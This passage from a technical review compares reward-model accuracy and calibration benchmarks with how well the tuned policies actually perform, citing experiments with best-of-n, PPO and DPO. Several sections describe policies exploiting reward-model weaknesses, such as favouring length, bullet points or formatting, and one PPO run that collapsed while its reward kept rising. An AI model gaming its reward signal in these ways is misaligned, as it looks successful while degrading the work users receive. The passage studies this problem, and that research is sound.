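Dropping ties also makes the test easier. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% raw agreement if each answer wins equally often. *DualEval* (2026) drops ties when it tests two reward models against the votes of people who had seen two chatbots' answers side by side. A proprietary reward model predicted the winner in 72–88% of cases, depending on the subject, and a public one in 57–71%.

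### What accuracy would imply if errors were random

Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, $r=r^*+z$, and both parts follow a Gaussian distribution. The correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true reward then satisfies

$$\rho^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

Draw two responses to a prompt at random. Let $U$ be the difference in their true rewards and $D$ the difference in their proxy scores, each divided by its standard deviation. Then $D=\rho U+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V$, where $V$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $U$. The point $(U,V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of $U$ changes at one line through the origin and the sign of $D$ at another, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos\rho$. The reward model gets the pair wrong when the point falls in one of the two wedges between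 the lines, which together take up a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the circle. So

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Under the same assumptions, a response with proxy score $c$ has an expected true reward of $\rho^2c$, with both measured from their averages. If best-of-n or reinforcement learning selects responses by proxy score alone and raises the average score by one point, expected true reward rises by $\rho^2$ points.

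| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Real share of a proxy gain, $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The middle column gives the improvement from best-of-$n$ as a fraction of what a perfect reward model would achieve with the same $n$. Choosing the truly best of four responses gains about 1.03 standard deviations of true reward. Choosing with a 75%-accurate reward model gains about 0.73, so a reward model can be useful even when half of the apparent gain is noise.

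The accuracy in the table is agreement with the true reward, but teams measure agreement with noisy labels. One correction is to model each labeller as seeing the true reward plus Gaussian noise. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, a perfect reward model would match a single labeller about 80% of the time, and a measured accuracy of 70% would imply a real share of about 0.52 instead of 0.35.

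In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) wrote the relation between accuracy and the real share as an integral and solved it numerically. The arcsine formula gives the same curve. Under these assumptions, true reward rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain however hard one optimises, so it gains less than the proxy but never falls.

Real reward models don't always behave this way. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some that were about as accurate as proxies in the first group. Independent noise can't explain that difference, so the errors must have had some structure that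 accuracy didn't measure.

For example, if 1% of a policy's responses have a serious fault, a reward model might give those responses the highest scores but rank all other pairs correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one faulty response, so accuracy is 98%. But best-of-100 returns a faulty response whenever the hundred include one, which happens 63% of the time. Accuracy counts each misranked pair once, however large the score gap, while optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses. Accuracy also leaves out the spread of the scores, which affects how fast a policy learns.

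### How the choice of pairs changes the result

Stiennon and colleagues showed how much a single reward model's accuracy can vary. They tested their 6.7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of pair and, for most kinds, had people make the same choices.

| Pair | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| A reference summary, and the same summary with the participants' roles reversed | 97.2% | not reported |
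| A summary, and a version that a labeller had improved with small edits | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same, when the improved version was shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Two summaries of a news article | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The third row shows a bias towards long summaries that is not visible in the overall figure for edited summaries. Testing only on the first kind of pair would make the reward model look nearly perfect.

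Accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses in the pairs. When both summaries came from a policy that had already been preference-tuned, the project's reward models agreed with labellers only 62% of the time. People find such pairs hard too, and on the most difficult ones the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time. But a reward model must compare such responses late in the policy's training, when they are better and more alike. Most held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs, and their responses often come from models other than the policy being trained.

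The quality of the responses in the test pairs may matter more than their source. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, which changed the policy more, accuracy was a better predictor when the pairs compared a very good response with a middling one.

Benchmark builders tend to favour pairs with a clear winner because those give reliable labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of public reward models, notes that several test sets contain pairs with a strong preference signal, while some preferences are inherently ill-defined. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examines less clear-cut cases. On 500 comparisons between answers to open-ended prompts, the rank correlation between people's ratings and the scores of one large reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, was 0.25. On the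 375 comparisons where people disagreed most, it was 0.17. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the average rating of a contested pair is usually close to neutral, which leaves little to predict. But the same reward model scores 95% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, so high accuracy there doesn't ensure that a model's scores closely follow people's ratings on open-ended prompts.

A reward model can also get a high score by favoring length and formatting, if the better responses in the test set are usually longer and have more headings and bullet points. RM-Bench, another public benchmark, tests for this by including each correct and each incorrect response in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. In the Easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the Normal pairs the styles match, and in the Hard pairs the incorrect response has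 the more elaborate style.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% of the Easy pairs right, 71.9% of the Normal ones and 42.1% of the Hard ones. The Hard score is below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that this reward model more often follows style when style and substance conflict. Six of the eight models in the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series still get only 55–70% of the Hard pairs right, against 90–93% of the Easy ones. Only the two built on Llama 3.1 8B come close to overcoming the problem, scoring 86.5% and 93.5% on the Hard pairs. An overall average can hide improvement on the Hard pairs. A debiasing method in the same paper raised a smaller model's Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered its Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%, and its overall average rose by less than two points.

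### How benchmark design changes the score

The Allen Institute for AI published *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. It consists of preference pairs that cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. According to its paper, some pairs differ in a subtle but verifiable way, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact. The labels on these pairs don't depend on taste, so human disagreement hardly limits accuracy on them, and a score near 100% is possible.

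When test prompts are public, they can end up in a reward model's training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a Skywork training set of about 80,000 pairs, from which the developers had to remove 4,957 because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Training a reward model on the earlier version in effect meant training it on part of the test.

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, makes the test harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The team also checked the prompts against twenty common language-model benchmarks and found no overlap. In most items, the correct response must outscore three incorrect ones. A reward model that wins 90% of single comparisons would win all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure is somewhat higher because all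 three involve the same correct response. For the same reason, guessing scores 25% rather than 12.5%.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, falls from 95.0% to 76.5%. Some of the drop comes from the format and the rest from harder material, so the lower scores don't mean that the models have become worse or that people would disagree with them more often.

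The benchmark has six subsets, and the overall score is their unweighted average. The table shows how the benchmark team decided which responses were correct and how two recent systems scored. The first system, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a conventional reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, a hybrid reward built without training a reward model. In the hybrid, a language model marks each response against criteria written in advance for that prompt and gives it an overall grade, and a program checks explicit requirements such as length.

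| Subset | Items | What makes a response correct | Skywork | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judge it accurate | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Math | 183 | It matches the majority answer, which the team then checked by hand | 77.6 | 88.1 |
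| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a written policy requires | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, while the others answer a slightly altered one | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers to an open question | 81.2 | 97.3 |
| **Average** | | | **84.1** | **85.1** |

The averages differ by one point, but the scores on Focus and Ties each differ by about 16 points, in opposite directions. A team improving open-ended writing would care about some of these subsets much more than others. Even Focus, the subset closest to ordinary writing, only tests whether a response is on topic, and none of the subsets tests which of two acceptable answers people would rather read.

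The Ties subset is the only part of the benchmark in which the size of the score gaps counts, because its questions have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.2 and "beige" 1.0. The order is right, but the two correct answers are 1.8 apart, while "green" is only 0.2 above the wrong answer. Training against such scores would push the policy to answer "red" every time.

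As of mid-2026, the highest published scores are around 85 or 86. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0 for a language model judge that can look up scoring criteria and run checks as needed. The same model scores 81.1 without these aids. With extra material for each item, such as a reference answer, the system reaches 86.0, but this gives it information the other reward models lack. The improvement over Skywork's 84.1 is small, and specialised methods still do much better on single subsets. A method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scores 81.9 on precise instruction following but only 72.4 on safety.

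Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they are reported under the benchmark's name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset and sets aside 500 other items for developing its method. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the math and safety subsets and splits each four-way choice into three pairwise comparisons, so guessing would again score 50% if each comparison counts separately. A smaller complication is that some judges grade in whole numbers and give several responses the same top grade. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds item-by-item results for 188 models, about 2% of the entries are fractional scores given for such ties.

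### Calibration

A reward model's scores imply probabilities as well as an order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of one point means that the higher-scoring response should win 73% of the time. The reward model is calibrated if responses win as often as its scores predict. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on which response scores higher. If a developer tripled every score, a one-point lead would become a three-point lead and the implied probability would rise from 73% to 95%, but the accuracy would stay the same.

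Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for reward models on RewardBench 2. They turned the four scores for each item into probabilities that each response is the best one:

$$P(i\text{ is best})=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{r_j}}$$

They then sorted the predictions into bins by probability and compared each bin's average prediction with how often its predictions came true. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half of a model's predictions average 0.9 and come true 80% of the time, and the other half average 0.6 and come true 60% of the time, the error is 0.05.

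Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but some did better on one measure than on the other. The correlation was strongest on the Focus and Safety subsets and weakest on Math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in Focus and Safety, so a model's confidence can vary with it, while in mathematics one small slip makes an otherwise good answer wrong. They left out the Ties subset, which doesn't fit the four-way format.

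Calibration on this benchmark differs from calibration to people's preferences. Each item has a right answer, so a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If readers split 60 to 40 between two well-written answers, a model calibrated to their preferences should give the more popular one a probability of 60%. Testing this requires several labels per pair, but many preference datasets have only one.

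Better calibration may also do little for the tuned policy. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with how far best-of-n fell short of what the gold reward would have achieved, and 0.06 with the shortfall under PPO. For accuracy on the same responses, both correlations were about 0.66. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a uniformly overconfident reward model selects the same responses as a calibrated one. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, tripling every score has the same effect as dividing the coefficient $\beta$ by three, so a team can undo it by tripling $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ can't correct a reward model that is overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others.

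## Experiments comparing reward-model accuracy with the tuned model

Researchers can test directly whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They measure the accuracy of several reward models, tune a copy of the same policy against each one and compare the tuned policies. Each reward model needs its own tuning run and evaluation, so most of these experiments cover fewer than twenty reward models. Researchers also optimise the policy in different ways and judge it by different standards, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

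### Flipped labels and a known gold reward

In the flipped-label experiment by Wen and colleagues, each of the ten reward models served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings of gold and proxy. All ten started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on about 105,000 preference pairs, and differed only in the share of labels that were flipped. The flips overlapped, so the training labels for a model with 10% flipped and one with 25% flipped would differ on only 15% of the pairs.

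For each pairing, the researchers measured how often gold and proxy agreed on the better response in RewardBench's pairs. They then tuned one copy of the policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

$$\text{share of gain kept}=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

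$J$ is the average gold reward of a policy's responses, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If tuning against the gold model raises the average from 1 to 3, and tuning against the proxy raises it from 1 to 2.5, the proxy gives 75% of the gold model's gain. The researchers used best-of-n with $n=1{,}280$, and PPO without a KL penalty.

| How well accuracy predicted the share of gain kept | Best-of-n | PPO |
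|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

If Kendall's correlation is $\tau$, the two orderings agree in a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of comparisons. The more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. In the last row, the most accurate proxy scores 1 if it also gave the best result, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. With PPO, it scored about as well as if it had always given the second-best policy out of nine.

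Proxies with nearly the same accuracy could keep quite different shares of the gain, so the researchers looked for a better test. One alternative used five responses per prompt instead of two, which allows ten comparisons instead of one. With freshly sampled responses, this raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Other ways of scoring the five responses reached 0.68 and 0.69. These improvements are small, given that the figures for pairs varied by about 0.04 between random draws of responses and RewardBench's original pairs had already reached 0.75 for best-of-n. Extra responses also require more labeling. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons constant, the benefit faded quickly for best-of-n and was negligible for PPO.

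Sampling the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably help either. For best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64, against 0.75 with RewardBench's mixture of models. For PPO, it was 0.65, against 0.61. The choice of prompts had a clearer effect. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on any other kind of prompt correlated at 0.34 or less. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because training on any of them changes the same parameters.

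The size of the PPO correlation is uncertain. The main experiment gave 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, but the researchers reported 0.48 for the same setting when they compared several penalties. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67 but made the most accurate proxy less likely to yield the best policy.

Random label flips are also a mild kind of error, because they make a reward model noisier without biasing it toward, say, long answers with many headings. When the researchers instead varied the amount of training data for each reward model, the correlation for best-of-n was much lower, possibly because those models were so similar in accuracy. They also tested publicly available reward models, using each to pick the best of 32 responses and GPT-4o to grade the chosen answers. Higher accuracy on RewardBench again generally went with better grades, but models with similar accuracy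 again got noticeably different results.

### Blind votes on nine tuned models

The Wen experiment had no human judges. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes both to measure accuracy and to judge the tuned policies. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They measured accuracy on 16,038 past comparisons between 20 chatbots, leaving out ties. They selected nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench.

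The researchers then used each reward model to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The untuned model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred half of a training pair, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected half. The researchers trained each copy on its pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without sampling new responses during training. They put the nine tuned models and, for comparison, three untuned models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. Voters learned the models' names only after voting.

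| Reward model | Accuracy on past human votes | Arena Score of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
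| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The Arena Score comes from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap between the top and bottom of the table means that the top model would beat the bottom one about 56% of the time. Untuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. One of these four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine.

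Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the Arena Scores better than any other metric the researchers tried on those votes. The correlation is about 0.71, but with only nine rows, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation drops to about 0.28 without the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracy and the highest Arena Scores, so the main evidence for accuracy comes from one family of reward models. Frick and three co-authors had helped to develop the Athene models, but that can't have influenced blind votes. A second set of tests, in which the reward model had to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one from the same language model, predicted the votes somewhat less well.

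The researchers used each of the nine reward models to rank the 20 chatbots and compared the ranking with the one from human votes. The agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the tuned models' Arena Scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, had the lowest pairwise accuracy of the nine but ranked the chatbots best, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This can happen because errors on single comparisons largely cancel when averaged over hundreds of comparisons per chatbot. Accuracy on single comparisons matters more in tuning, where the reward model has to compare responses that one policy wrote to the same prompt.

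Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score on its weakest category of prompt predicted the tuned model's performance better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest this is because tuning exploits the reward model's weaknesses. That is plausible, but they compared dozens of combinations of metric and category on nine models, so the best result would look strong partly by chance.

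Two features of the design probably made accuracy look more useful than it would be elsewhere. First, most of the tuning prompts came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena conversations as the accuracy test, and the final voters came from the same site. Second, the experiment used DPO with a fixed set of responses. In that setup the reward model scores only text from the untuned policy, so the policy can't gain reward by moving towards unusual responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO might require different qualities in a reward model.

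RewardBench did worse than the new test, and its scores correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for the benchmark to explain. A negative correlation in such a group doesn't show that RewardBench would fail to identify a very bad reward model.

### The same reward models under best-of-16 and PPO

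When Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, they compared its scores with results from both best-of-n sampling and PPO. For best-of-n, Tülu 3 8B SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average benchmark result of its selected responses was 0.87.

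This is the largest sample in any of these experiments, but the set-up made a high correlation more likely. The 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores. The researchers had tried generating the 16 responses with stronger language models, but dropped those models because so many of the responses were correct that even a bad reward model could hardly pick a wrong one. Six of the seven benchmarks have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and factual questions. The result is therefore better evidence about picking correct answers than about picking well-written ones.

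PPO gave different results. Starting from the same fine-tuned Tülu model, the researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. They tried various settings and reported the best checkpoint. The starting model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on the Tülu data or on both datasets | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
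| The same, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The two averages use different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a column. In the first row, reward models that differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 produced policies whose averages were within 1.2 points of one another. The reward model that scored 49.8 led to an average of 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 led to 59.8. All nine policies were about as good as the Tülu team's DPO policy, which scored 60.3.

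Whether accuracy seems to predict PPO results depends on whether the bad reward models are in the sample. Across the twelve reward models in the first two rows, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.88. Across the nine in the first row, it is −0.26, which with so few models is indistinguishable from zero. Some drop is inevitable when the range narrows. If the relationship is linear with correlation $\rho$, and the narrower group has $u$ times the original standard deviation in accuracy, the expected correlation is

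$$\rho'=\frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

The nine good reward models have about 0.31 times the spread of the twelve, and this narrower range alone would give an expected correlation of 0.50. The observed correlation is much lower, so the results probably did level off. Choosing the best checkpoint of each run may have added to the effect by hiding any deterioration in the policy that some reward models caused late in training.

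Across the same nine reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 result is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model. So RewardBench 2 isn't very good at separating decent reward models for best-of-n either, although it does better there than with PPO.

### Reward models from a different lineage

The three reward models in the last row of the table had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the best results with best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy with PPO. The one with the highest score, 72.6, raised the policy's average from 54.1 to 54.5, while a Tülu-based reward model with a score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2.

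Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have similar lineages by most standards. Both come from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer, but they differ in the later training that turned the base model into an assistant. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

Mismatched prompts had a smaller effect in the same direction. PPO used prompts from the Tülu preference data. Two reward models built on Tülu but trained only on Skywork's data led to averages of 57.0 and 58.5, at least a point below every Tülu-based reward model trained on the Tülu data with its labels intact. Their best-of-16 results were also unremarkable, so they may have been worse at judging this kind of response.

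That explanation doesn't work for the Llama-based reward models, which were better than the others at choosing among 16 responses from the starting policy and so could evidently judge its ordinary answers. The problem must have arisen during PPO, perhaps when the policy began to write responses unlike those it started with. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model may therefore push a Tülu policy towards traits that don't improve its performance, but the researchers did not test this.

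Lineage effects of this size may be specific to reinforcement learning. When Frick and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked sixth out of nine, behind one built on the unrelated InternLM2. The problem also occurs with the original RewardBench. The five mismatched reward models scored between 87.1 and 89.3 on it and none of the other twelve scored above 85.9, so a team choosing from the top of that leaderboard would have picked a mismatched model.

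For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise teams to train a reward model from their own policy's lineage, using the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model. For best-of-n, a team can reasonably use the highest-scoring reward model as it is.

### Do moderately accurate reward models work better?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

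Their policies were three sizes of T5, a family of older and much smaller language models. The largest of the three has 770 million parameters. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages, with 3,853 questions for training. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers got reward models of different accuracy by stopping the reward models' training at different points.

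| Quality judged | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues tuned the policies with PPO and stopped any run in which the policy moved too far from its starting point. For each quality and each size of T5, the highest-scoring policy had trained with a reward model of intermediate accuracy. They conclude that very accurate reward models can lead to overfitting.

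The last column is a serious problem for that conclusion, because the reward models that scored the policies were hardly more accurate than the best ones used for training, and no person read the answers. Suppose the evaluator gives a higher score to a policy trained with a 65%-accurate relevance model than to one trained with a 69%-accurate model. Since the evaluator is wrong about 30% of the time, the higher-scoring answers could be better, or they could be the kind it overrates.

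Chance could also produce the pattern. Each quality has only one most accurate reward model and many in the middle, and if ten reward models were all equally good for training, the most accurate would give the best result only one time in ten. The list of settings gives a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much the results would change if the experiment were repeated. The agreement of all nine combinations is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the three sizes of T5 shared the same task, training data and evaluators.

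The design also doesn't isolate accuracy, because training a reward model for longer changes the level and spread of its scores as well as making it more accurate. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best small policy gave higher and more varied rewards for relevance, higher but less varied rewards for factuality, and lower but more varied rewards for completeness. These differences vary in direction across the three qualities, so they don't suggest a single explanation, though the spread of scores can affect how fast a policy learns.

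The experiment supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that better reward models don't always yield better language models, but it gives little reason to choose a less accurate reward model. Even the "highly accurate" reward models were right only 69–77% of the time. In the larger experiments, higher accuracy usually helped or made no difference once the reward model was decent, and the clear exceptions involved a mismatch with the policy.

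### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models, which are language models that compare two responses, write an explanation and then name the better one. The researchers began with two that had almost the same accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference pairs, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%. Their scores were also within a point of each other on two other benchmarks.

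Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B then each served as the judge in a PPO run that started from Qwen3-8B. The policy received a reward of +1 when the judge preferred its response to another model's reference response, and −1 when the judge did not or when the response was much longer than the reference. Mean reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on a set of benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

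To find out why, Lai and colleagues examined the explanations. In one illustration, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One response is sympathetic and the other is cold. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic one, but its explanation is that the bulleted list makes the advice easier to scan. A policy trained against this judge could earn rewards by adding bullet points.

The researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the explanation for every correct verdict with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the explanations didn't match for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. The researchers also calculated a stricter accuracy that counts a verdict only if both the choice and the explanation are right. It is about 44.5% for Qwen3-14B, or $0.741\times(1-0.40)$, and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

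They also trained four judges, two from Qwen3-8B and two from Qwen3-14B. In each pair, one judge earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the other only when its explanation also matched the reference. The table gives both kinds of accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the policy's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before tuning.

| Judge | Ordinary accuracy | Stricter accuracy | Policy's average |
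|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and explanations | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and explanations | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | collapsed |

Across these judges, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the policy's average, and stricter accuracy correlated at 0.95. The corresponding correlations were 0.38 and 0.92 on the second benchmark, and 0.22 and 0.96 on the third.

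Most of the contrast between the two measures on HelpSteer3 comes from the run that collapsed, which used RRM-32B as the judge. Without that run, the correlation is about 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for stricter accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, removing it raises the correlation for ordinary accuracy to about 0.65 and lowers the correlation for stricter accuracy to 0.81 and 0.92. The stricter measure still does better, but with six judges the difference is far less certain. A team would most want a warning about a judge like RRM-32B, but the researchers developed the stricter measure to explain that failure, so flagging RRM-32B isn't an independent test of the measure. RRM-32B was also the only judge from outside the Qwen3 family, and the policy was a Qwen3 model, so the difference in model family may have contributed to the failure.

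The best evidence for checking explanations comes from comparing judges that differ only in their training. The two trained versions of Qwen3-8B had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but the one with better explanations produced a policy that scored 2.1 points higher. Training on verdicts alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy was half a point worse. The Qwen3-14B result points the other way, since training on verdicts lowered the judge's stricter accuracy by more than four points, yet the resulting policy was slightly better.

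Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, or compiled them from human comments, and also judged whether other explanations matched them. On all three benchmarks, it had the lowest rate of mismatched explanations of any model tested, so the measure may partly reflect resemblance to Gemini. People checked 53 of its decisions and mostly agreed with them, with an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines missed and false matches). No people judged the tuned policies. Most of the improvement in their average scores came from open-ended conversation benchmarks that rely on model judges, while scores on mathematics, science and coding changed little or fell.

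### How the results fit together

Together, the experiments suggest that accuracy is a good way to screen out bad reward models and a fairly good predictor of best-of-n results. It is a poor predictor of which of the remaining reward models will work best in reinforcement learning.

Screening works because no method works well with a reward model that is often wrong. Malik and colleagues' worst reward model, which scored 6.1, reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Better reward models differ by only a few points in accuracy, but they still differ just as much in lineage, training data and the kinds of mistake they make. A gap of a point or two near the top of a leaderboard is far smaller than the 19-point range over which Malik and colleagues found no trend.

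Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO because best-of-n never changes the policy. The reward model only chooses among responses that the starting policy would write anyway, which are roughly the kind of text that accuracy tests use. With 16 responses, as in Malik and colleagues' test, the selected responses are only 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy still had a correlation of 0.75 with the result at $n=1{,}280$, or 6.2 nats. PPO repeatedly updates the policy using the reward model's scores, so the policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, including text that no accuracy test contains. The failures of RRM-32B and the Llama-based reward models fit this account, since accuracy predicted neither.

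The type of error also matters. Wen and colleagues varied accuracy with random flips, which have no direction for a policy to exploit, and found a moderate correlation even with PPO. Actual reward models also make systematic errors that a policy can exploit, such as scoring lists too highly.

These studies give only indirect evidence of how well reward-model accuracy predicts what people think of a policy after reinforcement learning, which is what a team tuning an assistant usually wants to know. Frick and colleagues had people judge the tuned policies, but they used DPO on responses from the untuned model. The experiments with PPO judged the policies by gold reward models, checkable tasks or model judges instead of people.

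## Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly

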